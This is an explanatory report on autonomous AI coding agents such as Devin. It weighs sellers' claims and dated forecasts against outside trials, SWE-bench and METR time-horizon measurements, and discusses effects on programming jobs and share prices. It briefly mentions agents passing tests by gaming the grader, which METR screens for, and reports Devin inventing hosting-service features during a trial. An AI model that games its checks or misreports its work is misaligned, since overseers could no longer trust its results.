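# Claims about autonomous AI software engineers, and their effect on programming jobs and share prices

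## What is an AI software engineer, and what would it have to do?

An "AI software engineer" is a program that, according to its seller, does the whole job of a human software engineer. The phrase spread after 12 March 2024, when *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented a product of the start-up Cognition under that name. Such a product is a coding agent, an AI system that takes a task, plans it, edits files, runs programs and submits the result with little help. A coding assistant does less, suggesting code while a person writes and leaving each step to that person. Both run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and code to predict what comes next.

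Whether a coding agent should be called an AI software engineer depends on what software engineers do at work, and writing code is a modest share of that.

### One feature, from request to upkeep

Suppose a company rents appointment software to hair salons, and the salons ask for a small change that would let clients move their own bookings from a phone.

An engineer and a product manager first have to decide the details, such as how late a client may change an appointment, whether the deposit carries over, and what happens if the stylist has left. They write up their decisions as an "issue", an entry in the project's shared task list. Many companies keep that list and the code itself on GitHub, a platform owned by Microsoft.

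The engineer who takes the issue makes a separate copy of the code, called a "branch", and works there without disturbing anyone. The change affects perhaps a dozen files, including those for the calendar, the reminder messages and the payment rules. The engineer saves the work in "commits", which are bundles of related changes with a short description that anyone can undo later. The engineer then runs the program and a set of small automatic checks, for instance that two clients can never be booked into the same slot. Some checks fail, and the engineer goes back to the code.

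When the checks pass, the engineer opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others can check before it joins the product. In the code review, a colleague reads the changes, asks what happens on the night the clocks go back, and returns the work for a fix. After the fix, the colleague merges the changes, accepting them into the main body of code. Some days later the company puts out a release, a version of the software that the salons can use.

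The work continues after that. If a salon near a time-zone border reports that clients are arriving an hour early, someone has to find out why. The feature has to keep working for years as phones and payment services change, and someone at the company has to be responsible for it when it breaks.

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), describes software engineering as a sandwich, with an "execute" layer between a "decide" layer on top and a "deliver" layer below. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2026) summary, deciding covers framing the problem, setting priorities and planning; executing covers designing and writing the code; and delivering covers testing, integration, deployment and maintenance. Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that execution was only ever about a third of the job (Fortune, 2026).

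*Time Warp*, by Kumar, Goel and colleagues, surveyed 484 Microsoft developers about how they spend their working week. According to a summary by DX, a company that studies developer productivity, coding took 11% of their time, slightly less than meetings and other communication at 12%. Debugging took 9%, designing systems 6% and code review 5%. Coding, debugging and design together make 26%, a little less than Narayanan's third. These are developers' own estimates at a single large company, so the exact shares will differ elsewhere.

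### Three generations of tools

Autocomplete came first. GitHub previewed Copilot in June 2021 and opened it to all developers a year later. Copilot reads what the programmer has typed and proposes the next line or a whole function. The engineer at the salon-software company would still have to open each of those dozen files, decide where the new code goes, and run it. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, added conversation, but the engineer still had to copy the answers across by hand. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, classify tools by who operates the computer, so they put chatbots and autocomplete in the same generation.

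Interactive agents reached a mass market between late 2024 and early 2025. The code editors Cursor and Windsurf added agent modes in November 2024. GitHub followed in February 2025, the same month Anthropic previewed Claude Code. With these tools, the engineer describes a change in ordinary English. The agent searches the code, edits several files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, while the engineer watches, interrupts and approves.

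Autonomous agents work without anyone watching. Devin was an early example, in 2024, so the generations of tools overlap. Large sellers entered the market in May 2025, when OpenAI launched its Codex agent and GitHub launched its own. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how GitHub's agent works. A developer assigns it an issue, as they would to a colleague. The agent starts up on a rented machine in a data centre, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and files the result as a draft pull request. The developer then gets a notification and can merge the work, reject it or ask for changes.

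The table's steps from code to release follow Demirer and colleagues. The rows for testing and for the start and end of the process are additions.

| Step | Autocomplete | Interactive agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | Person | Person | Person |
| Writing code | Person, with suggestions | Agent, with a person watching | Agent |
| Editing across files | Person | Agent, with a person watching | Agent |
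| Testing | Person | Agent runs tests, with a person watching | Agent runs tests |
| Commits and pull request | Person | Person, with the agent's help | Agent |
| Review and merge | Person | Person | Person |
| Release | Person | Person | Person |
| Maintenance | Person | Person, handing over some repairs | Person, handing over some repairs |

A person usually merges an agent's work, but nothing technical stops a company from letting the agent do it. There is also no sharp line between interactive and autonomous agents. Codex and Claude Code can work either way, depending on how closely someone supervises them.

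A tool's launch date is a poor guide to when it became good enough to rely on. The programmer Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, dates this to November 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made coding agents, which had often made mistakes, reliable enough for daily use. That is one experienced user's judgement, but the use of agents since then makes a much later date seem unlikely. In GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's yearly count of activity on its platform, more than 40% of September's pull requests, or 110 million, began as an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, points out that GitHub counted only the agents it could detect, so the true share may be higher. The figure also measures who wrote the first draft of a pull request, not how much of the code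 an agent wrote, and every draft still had to be reviewed and merged.

### Tasks, jobs and the number of jobs

People often treat three claims as one: that AI can do a programming task, that it can do a programmer's job, and that there will be fewer programmers. Each claim can be true even if the next one is false.

Take the task first. Demirer and colleagues distinguish a tool that speeds up a person (augmentation) from one that produces the work itself but needs a person to check it (partial automation) and one whose output needs no checking (full automation). In slightly simplified notation, they write the useful output of any one step as

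$$e = B\,h_p + \min(a,\ \varphi\,h_r)$$

Here $h_p$ is the time a person spends doing the work directly and $B$ is how much AI speeds that up. The amount an agent produces is $a$, the time a person spends reviewing it is $h_r$, and $\varphi$ is how much output a person can review per hour. Say an agent drafts 50 pull requests in a day, and an engineer has five hours to review them at four an hour. The company gets 20 usable pull requests, and would still get 20 if the agent drafted 500. Only a higher $\varphi$ or more hours of review would raise that number. Full automation is the limit as $\varphi$ goes to infinity.

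A job is a bundle of such tasks, so automating one of them frees only the time it used to take. If execution is a third of an engineer's work, as Narayanan estimates, and an agent did all of it instantly, the engineer could finish 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times as much work. If the agent took over only the 11% of their time that the Microsoft developers spent on coding, the gain would be about 12%. Both figures assume that the rest of the job stays the same size. Narayanan thinks it is growing, because cheaper building tempts companies to start more projects. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that coding productivity rose with AI tools, but the gains did not fully reach software output or employment, partly because agents' work piled up at review.

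The number of jobs also depends on how much software people want. If the salon company has 90 engineers and gets the 1.5-fold gain, it needs only 60 of them to produce the same amount of software as before. If cheaper features bring in enough new salons that it wants 50% more software, it needs all 90. If it wants twice as much, it needs 120. Nobody can tell from a purely technical test of an agent which of these will happen.

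A company can also shrink its workforce without layoffs, by not replacing people who leave. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that AI affects employment through slower hiring rather than dismissals. They explain that experienced staff have unwritten knowledge of the company's systems, which lets them direct an agent well. If they are right, layoffs could stay low while new graduates struggle to find a first job.

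### What a share price reflects

A share is a slice of ownership in a company, and it entitles the holder to a slice of whatever the company pays its owners from now on. What someone will give for it today therefore depends on the profits they expect in future years. Money that arrives later is worth less than money now, because it is uncertain and because the buyer could have invested elsewhere in the meantime. If the company will pay $D$ per share next year, investors expect that payment to grow at a rate $g$ every year after, and they want a yearly return of $r$ (which must be larger than $g$), then the price comes to

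$$P = \frac{D}{r - g}$$

Suppose the salon-software company will pay $5 a share next year, investors expect 5% growth, and they want a 10% return. The price is 5 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = $100. Then a start-up shows an agent building a booking system in an afternoon, and investors lower their growth forecast to 3%. The price becomes 5 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03), or about $71. That is a fall of 29%, although the company hasn't lost any customers and next year's payment is unchanged.

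So a price can move on a claim well before anyone knows whether the claim is true. A sharp fall shows that investors changed their minds about something, but not necessarily about AI. If growth expectations had stayed at 5% but higher interest rates had led investors to want a 12% annual return, the price would also have dropped to $71. Prices respond to surprises, so if most investors already believed that agents would hurt the company, another impressive demonstration might not move them.

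### Three kinds of firm

A company that sells coding agents is forecasting its own sales when it claims that agents can do an engineer's job. Sellers such as Cognition, Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub increasingly charge by use. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reports that GitHub's large business customers can now have every Copilot feature without a separate subscription and pay for the "AI credits" they use. Under this pricing, an agent that takes on longer tasks can bring in more money per customer, though it also costs the seller more to run. A seller whose shares don't trade on an exchange has no daily share price, only the valuation investors agreed on when they last put money in.

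The same claim could help or hurt companies that rent out software by subscription (software as a service, or SaaS), because their own engineers may build faster, but so may their customers. A salon chain could ask an agent for a booking system and cancel its subscription. It might not even need a programmer, since Quispe and Xu list a separate group of app builders, including v0, Bolt.new and Lovable, that turn a written description into a working web application for people who don't code. The chain would still have to do the work other than coding, such as deciding how the system handles deposits. It would also have no vendor to call about any booking errors when the clocks change.

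The largest group is the companies that employ programmers, among them banks, retailers, carmakers and software firms. Agents could let them spend less on software or get more of it for the same money. At Google, for example, chief executive Sundar Pichai said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers still approving it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Lower costs may not bring lasting profits, because if every bank saves the same amount on software, competition may pass much of the saving on to the banks' customers.

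Some firms belong in every group. Microsoft sells GitHub Copilot and office software subscriptions, and employs many thousands of programmers, so news that an agent can replace an engineer could raise its expected profits in some ways and lower them in others.

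## What have the sellers claimed, and which claims held up?

Cognition was about four months old when it launched Devin on 12 March 2024. In the launch post, Wu, its chief executive, called Devin the first AI software engineer, "a tireless, skilled teammate" with its own command line, code editor and web browser. For example, he said Devin had built a website and put it online, fixed a bug in an open-source algebra program, and set up the fine-tuning (further training) of a large language model given only a link to the code. He also mentioned a $21 million funding round led by the venture capital firm Founders Fund.

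Cognition reported that its AI software developer, Devin, resolved 13.86% of the problems it was given from SWE-bench, a standard test made of real bug reports and requests from open-source projects. Devin worked without help. The previous best unassisted system resolved 1.96%, and the best system that was told in advance which files to edit resolved 4.80%. Cognition ran Devin on a random quarter of the problems, which is enough to rule out luck as the source of a sevenfold improvement. The choice of competitors matters more, because the comparison left out newer models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, as The Decoder pointed out in *Cognition unveils AI-powered software developer Devin for better programming*. Those models might have narrowed the gap.

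The same number means that Devin failed on about six problems in seven. Gergely Orosz wrote in *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*, a newsletter issue from that month, that a junior engineer should do at least as well, and noted that Cognition hadn't used Devin on any part of its own website. Outlook Business reported the 13.86% score in *Cognition AI Launches Devin, World's First AI Software Engineer*, but also told readers that Devin doesn't make mistakes when it writes code, which the launch post never claimed.

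Cognition also said, without giving figures, that Devin had passed practical engineering interviews at leading AI companies and completed real jobs on Upwork, a website where freelancers find work. Developers with early access were enthusiastic. LeadDev's *What is Devin and can it really replace developers?* (2024) quotes Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, as saying that the examples weren't cherry-picked. Wu thanked Collison and other backers in the launch post.

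### The Upwork video and the first outside trials

Cognition published a video titled "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle", in which Devin takes on a job involving an old computer-vision program. In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went through the video step by step. The customer had asked for instructions for running the program on a rented server, but Devin wrote code instead. Some of the errors Devin fixed were in files it had created. The program's own instructions still worked after a one-line change, so the job needed hardly any coding. Brown did it in about half an hour, while the time stamps in the video show Devin working for hours and into the next day. Futurism's *Blame Devin* quotes Brown as saying, "All of this stuff makes it look like Devin did a bunch of work."

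The mismatch between what Cognition advertised and what Devin did is well established, because anyone can check most of this against the video. Several developers said Cognition lied on purpose, but that is an allegation. Brown's analysis covers a single job, and Devin may have done better on others. However, outside researchers have not been able to reproduce the Upwork results, according to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*.

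Longer trials became possible in December 2024, when Cognition opened Devin to paying teams at $500 a month. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) report giving it 20 tasks from their own work at the research lab Answer.AI. They counted 14 failures, three successes and three inconclusive results. Devin succeeded at two of the eight new projects, one of the three research tasks and none of the nine tasks on existing code. The salon booking change would have been a task on existing code.

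Some of the failures wasted a lot of time. Devin spent more than a day trying to put several applications into a single deployment on a hosting service that doesn't allow it, and made up features of the service. A team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts at one small feature, gave up, and wrote it in about 90 minutes. The team also couldn't predict which tasks would work. This may have mattered more than the failure rate, because an engineer can get good use out of a tool that reliably does only a few kinds of job.

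A second trial had similar results. In *Testing Devin*, tuliren (2024), an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, spent $212 trying Devin on ten tasks for the company's chat application. Only the simplest task succeeded fully, and one other succeeded partly. The two trials together produced four full successes in 30 tasks. These are small samples, and in both trials the testers chose the tasks and judged the results themselves. Reporters sometimes rounded in the opposite direction from Outlook Business. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* gets its 85% by counting Answer.AI's three inconclusive results as failures, but Answer.AI's own failure rate was 70%.

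By the following April the Liquid AI engineer was paying for Devin out of pocket. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (tuliren, 2025) compared it to having three to five interns per engineer. Five was roughly the limit because a person still had to finish each piece of work. tuliren also wrote that Devin still failed when tasks became slightly more complex, and that engineers who had worked closely with it wouldn't fear for their jobs.

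### What Cognition reported later

*Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, which Cognition published in November 2025, reports that customers and colleagues had merged 67% of Devin's recent pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier. The older figure fits the outside trials fairly well, since it covers about the same period. By Cognition's own count, about two-thirds of Devin's pull requests were not being merged when it first went on general sale.

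The appraisal rated Devin as senior at understanding a large body of code and junior at execution. Devin did best on tasks with clear requirements and a checkable result that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. One bank had to move hundreds of thousands of files off an old system, and Devin took three to four hours per file, compared with 30 to 40 for an engineer. Devin could not take an ambiguous project from start to finish, and it usually did worse if someone changed the requirements halfway through. The appraisal was frank about these limits, and the Devin it describes is less capable than the software engineer in the launch post.

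Outsiders have since counted Devin's pull requests on public GitHub. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which covers projects with at least 100 stars (a star is roughly a bookmark), found that maintainers accepted 61.6% of 2,252 pull requests from Devin, the lowest rate of five agents. The others ranged from 68.0% for GitHub Copilot to 77.9% for OpenAI's Codex. But Devin entered the data months before most of its rivals, and the paper warns that such differences may reflect where people used the agents more than how good they were. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimated that the odds of a merge (merged pull requests for every unmerged one) were about seven times as high for Claude's work as for Devin's, and found that Devin's merge rate had risen over the year.

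The most recent count comes from Amplifying's *Devin* (2026), a tracker of AI tools. Between 24 August and 18 October 2026, people merged 58,822 of Devin's 83,590 public pull requests, or 70.4%. So Cognition's claim of steady improvement holds up. The quality of the merged work is harder to judge, because only 18.3% of merged pull requests in Amplifying's sample had a review by a person other than the author, and half of all merges came within 23 minutes. In company-owned or better-known projects, 51.6% had a human review.

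Large customers have kept buying. Shao (2026) reports in *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* that 14,000 engineers at Citigroup use Devin. Jane Fraser, the bank's chief executive, told investors in October that spending on outside technology vendors had fallen 30% in a year because the bank was doing more of the work itself. Fraser has no obvious reason to flatter Cognition, so her statement is better evidence than the testimonials on the company's website. But a fall in payments to contractors is little evidence of how many engineers the bank needs. In December Cognition (2026) reported that daily merges of Devin's pull requests had almost doubled since September.

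The wording of the claim has hardly changed. Cognition's October 2026 sales page is titled *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer*. Wu has made milder claims in interviews. In April 2025 Wu expected AI to make engineers at large companies five times as productive, and gave the complexity of old code as a reason it wouldn't replace them (TBPN Digest, *Cognition's Scott Wu launches agent-native IDE for Devon*, 2025). A year later Wu placed Devin "somewhere between a junior and a mid-level engineer", depending on the task, and said of replacing humans that "It has never been our view" (TechCrunch, *Cognition's Scott Wu says AI coding agents shouldn't replace humans*, 2026). The launch post supports this, since it refers to teammates and to tasks "for you to review". But calling the product a software engineer makes it easy to hear a threat to engineers' jobs.

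### Forecasts with a date on them

Heads of larger companies have gone further than Wu, and several gave deadlines.

| Who | When and where | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI | Mid-2023, podcast | No programmers in five years | Mid-2028 |
| Matt Garman, Amazon Web Services | June 2024, internal talk, later leaked | In 24 months, "or some amount of time", most developers might not be coding | About June 2026 |
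| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | January 2025, Joe Rogan's podcast | Probably in 2025, an AI that can "effectively be a sort of midlevel engineer" | End of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10 March 2025, Council on Foreign Relations | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months, and "essentially all" in twelve | September 2025 and March 2026 |
| Kevin Scott, Microsoft | Spring 2025, podcast | AI generating 95% of code within five years | Spring 2030 |
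| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026, Davos | In six to twelve months, models doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do | January 2027 |

In February 2024 Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia told a summit in Dubai that the industry's job was to make computing technology such that "nobody has to program". His claim isn't in the table because it gave no date by which to check it.

Zuckerberg's deadline for an AI mid-level engineer passed without one. He never defined the term, but six weeks before the year ended Cognition was still calling its own agent junior at execution, and Wu's description, "between a junior and a mid-level engineer", came five months after the year ended. The forecast looks perhaps a year too early, though the meaning of "mid-level engineer" is open to a lot of argument.

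Amodei's first forecast failed for the industry as a whole but came true at some AI companies. Even at Google, AI was generating only about 50% of new code in autumn 2025. In a survey by the code-checking company Sonar, 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed that year, EconoTimes reports. Amodei said that autumn that AI was already writing 90% of the code inside Anthropic. The second half of the forecast, that AI would write essentially all code, had a similar result. Google was at 75% in April 2026, a month after the deadline. Cognition, which makes coding agents, reached essentially all about two months late. According to its *More Devins in More Places* (2026), Devin committed 89% of the code from the company's engineers in May, and other AI agents committed the rest.

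Garman hedged his forecast so heavily that it could hardly be wrong. Nobody has counted how many developers have stopped writing code by hand. The closest measure is GitHub's figure for the share of pull requests drafted by agents, which more than doubled between March and September 2026. Garman was therefore right about the direction and probably somewhat early.

The Davos forecast has a few weeks left to run. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder coding test and said that software engineering by agents "remains far from solved". Models struggle to work out what a user intends, respect unwritten constraints, and foresee the long-term effects of a change. The best model on the test scored 45.5%. Newer models have come out since, but the forecast's "maybe all" looks out of reach by January, and whether its "most" comes true depends on what one counts.

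### A share of the code and a share of the work

Much of the confusion over these forecasts comes from treating the share of code that AI writes as the share of engineering that AI does. The Next Web rounded Cognition's published 89% figure to 90% and reasoned that a tool that could automate that much of a company's coding output would replace a significant part of its engineering workforce (*Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation*).

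Cognition's own November appraisal put coding at only 20% of an engineer's week. If an agent writes 89% of the code and saves a proportional amount of coding time, it takes over about 18% of the work (0.89 × 0.20). Engineers then spend some of the saved time writing instructions and reading the results.

AI's share of a team's code can also rise without changing anyone's work. Suppose a team writes 100,000 lines of code a year by hand, then buys an agent for tasks that nobody had time for, such as adding tests and moving old programs to a newer system. If the agent produces 300,000 lines, AI writes 75% of the team's code, though the engineers write as much as before. Something similar is probably happening at many companies, since Wu told TechCrunch that Devin largely handles the many small maintenance tasks that many programmers don't like doing.

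The share of code credited to AI doesn't measure how much of the thinking AI did. An engineer may spend a morning deciding how a payment rule should work, dictate it to an agent almost line by line, and commit the result under the agent's name. The published figures also aren't directly comparable, because Google's 75% covers code that AI generated and engineers approved, Cognition's 89% is based on which program made the commit, and Sonar's 42% is people's own guess and includes code that AI only assisted with. Scott, who made the 95% forecast for Microsoft, said in the same interview that it would not mean AI was doing the software engineer's job.

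In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. This figure comes closer to measuring work, and it is far below the 90% that Amodei gave for code a year earlier. However, research isn't the same as software engineering, and a company's judgement of who leads a task is subjective.

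### Collapses and court cases

Builder.ai is the usual example of a claim that did not hold up. The Microsoft-backed London start-up sold custom apps that it said AI would largely assemble. In 2019, when the company was called Engineer.ai, the Wall Street Journal reported that human engineers were doing most of the work it credited to AI. In May 2025 the company announced that it was entering insolvency, after a lender had seized $37 million from its accounts. It had already cut its estimate of 2024 sales from $220 million to about $55 million.

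A story soon spread online that Builder.ai's AI had been nothing but 700 engineers in India. Former employees disputed this, saying that the company did depend on large numbers of human developers but had also built working AI tools. The insolvency and the lowered sales figures are established, while the 700 engineers are a rumour with some truth behind it. Reports that Builder.ai and a business partner billed each other to inflate their sales are allegations, which the partner denied. The company's failure seems to have had more to do with its accounts than with its AI.

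Regulators have brought cases over AI washing, which means overstating the role of AI in a product. On 18 March 2024, six days after Devin's launch, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. The firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. That September the Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the commission, DoNotPay had never tested whether its product worked as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. In April 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by promising that AI completed purchases, when contractors in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

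"First AI software engineer" is nearly the same slogan as "first robot lawyer", but Cognition, unlike the robot lawyer's seller, had tested its product and published the score, which was low. In the investment and shopping cases, the authorities disputed whether the advertised AI was doing the work at all. Nobody seriously doubts that Devin writes code, but people disagree about how much of an engineer's job that covers, and there is no agreed standard that a regulator could hold a seller to.

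### Reasons to exaggerate, and times the sellers were right

Orosz gave a commercial explanation for the launch in 2024. GitHub Copilot already had more than 1.3 million paying developers at about $20 a month, a price that start-ups could hardly match. Nobody had a reason to switch to a slightly better assistant from a new company, so one of the few ways to enter the market was to promise a full replacement for engineers. Magic.dev had just raised $100 million to build a "superhuman software engineer" without showing a product. Cognition also benefited quickly from its promise. Within three weeks of the launch, it was seeking a valuation of $2 billion, as Mollman (2024) reported in *AI startup Cognition Labs, founded in November, seeks $2 billion valuation*.

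Orosz added that people have been announcing the end of programmers since the 1960s. The programming language COBOL, designed in 1959, was supposed to let business staff write their own programs, but it created demand for COBOL programmers. Cognition's customers now use the company's tools to document some of the code those programmers wrote.

However, sellers' self-interest justifies checking their claims without being a good reason to assume they are false. Sellers see unreleased models and their own customers' usage, which critics usually don't. In the April 2025 interview, Wu predicted fivefold gains and also that AI would win a gold medal at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In July, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score. Orosz, who had no agent to sell, called the idea that AI developers would do most of the work "necessary messaging"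 for start-ups, and expected better versions of Copilot instead. Copilot did get better, partly by adding an agent that takes an issue and returns a pull request.

Some of the sellers' numbers are still hard to believe. In 2025 Wu said that the coding work AI could do had been doubling four to six times a year, a 16- to 64-fold annual increase, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer. It isn't clear how one would measure that. Cognition's goal for its own use of Devin was easier to check. The company wanted Devin to produce half of its pull requests by the end of 2025, according to TokenRing's *The World's First Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2025). It seems to have missed by a wide margin. If Summify's *Devin's 80% Moment*, a machine-written summary of a talk, is right, Devin's share of the company's commits, a slightly different measure, was 16% in January 2026 and 80% by March.

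## How much engineering work can agents do alone?

Devin's 13.86% was a score on SWE-bench, and for about two years sellers of coding agents mostly showed progress on that test or on a cleaned-up version of it. SWE-bench uses real cases from GitHub in which someone reported a problem and someone else fixed it. For example, users of an open-source calendar program might report that it rejects 29 February, and a volunteer might repair the code and add an automatic check to catch the bug if it returns. For each task, the project is restored to its state just before the repair.

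The model gets the old code and the bug report, but not the volunteer's repair or the new check. It searches the project, chooses which files to edit, and changes them. A program then runs the new check, which failed on the old code and should now pass, and the project's older checks, which should still pass. Nobody reads the code, so the project's maintainers might still reject a patch that passes.

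Some of the original tasks turned out to be impossible, and in August 2024 OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented a smaller set that people had checked. It has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects, according to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI uses only the 484 tasks that it could get to work on its own machines.

### Why SWE-bench stopped being useful

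By early 2026 the best score on the checked set had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before, a gain of about 30 tasks out of 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test, and found two serious problems with the test.

Some hidden checks reject correct work. Suppose the bug report calls for a warning when a user types an impossible date. The volunteer's check may require the exact wording of the volunteer's own warning, which wasn't in the report. A model that writes a good warning in other words then fails.

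The other problem is contamination, meaning the answers were in the models' training data. The projects and their repairs are public, and a model that saw a repair during training may be reproducing it instead of solving the problem. Faulty checks push scores down and contamination pushes them up, so an 80.9% score could be too high or too low, and there is no simple way to correct it.

I doesn't follow that the whole rise since 2024 was an illusion.

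Contamination alone probably can't explain a rise of that size. The repairs were just as public when Devin scored 13.86% on the original set, though newer models may memorise more.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which uses longer tasks from public and private projects and again grades them with hidden checks. It didn't stay useful for long either. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, which then examined the new test in a similar way. The best score on Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 was 45.5% in October, so that test still had room to measure improvement.

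Faults like these are common. Epoch AI reviewed eight AI benchmarks in October and found that one passed, three were flawed, and four had too little information to judge (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Measuring tasks in human hours

An employer can't tell from a pass rate, even a perfect one, how large the tasks were. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures each task by how long it takes skilled people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model has a predicted 50% chance of completing.

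METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times tasks and tests agents on them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate. An agent then attempts every task six times, and a program grades the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed by gaming the grader.

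METR next fits a curve to the results. Written in terms of the horizon, it is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. An agent with a two-hour horizon and, for simplicity, a $\beta$ of 1 has a 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%, chance of success on a two-hour task. Its chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 80%, on a half-hour task and 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%, on an eight-hour task. If the salon-software company wanted work that succeeds at least four times in five, it would need to limit this agent to tasks of half an hour or less.

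Actual results are more uneven than the curve suggests. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore mostly reflects which tasks the agent can do, and only partly chance variation between attempts.

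METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Completing many short tasks doesn't give an agent a long horizon, since METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### A working week, roughly

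In 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with roughly a one-in-five chance of passing 40.

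METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the previous rate.

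The exact task lengths are much less certain than their growth. Cotra's 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few very long tasks and the human times for many of those were guesses. In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but timing people on tasks that take weeks is expensive, so the working-week figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

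Outside statisticians have reached similar conclusions. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more, rising by 28–47% when people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, were counted. A consistent error in the timings as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

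Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between about two and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. If that is right, the later gains on METR's chart are harder to dismiss than some of the early ones.

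METR's own warnings mostly concern the kind of task it has measured. The full title of the 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, a job its own researchers do. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

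METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. This seems inconsistent with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can be competent and still not worth running. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on work like this will remain hard to establish.

### When people judge the work

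An engineer who has worked on the same software for three years knows things about it that no task description contains. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let an agent replace eight hours of an experienced employee's day. Its tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, with complete instructions and a definite right answer.

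The AI companies' own figures suggest the same. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to quantify the gap by comparing extrapolations of METR's chart with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, so an extrapolated horizon of ten hours would correspond to about 18 minutes on OpenAI's internal work.

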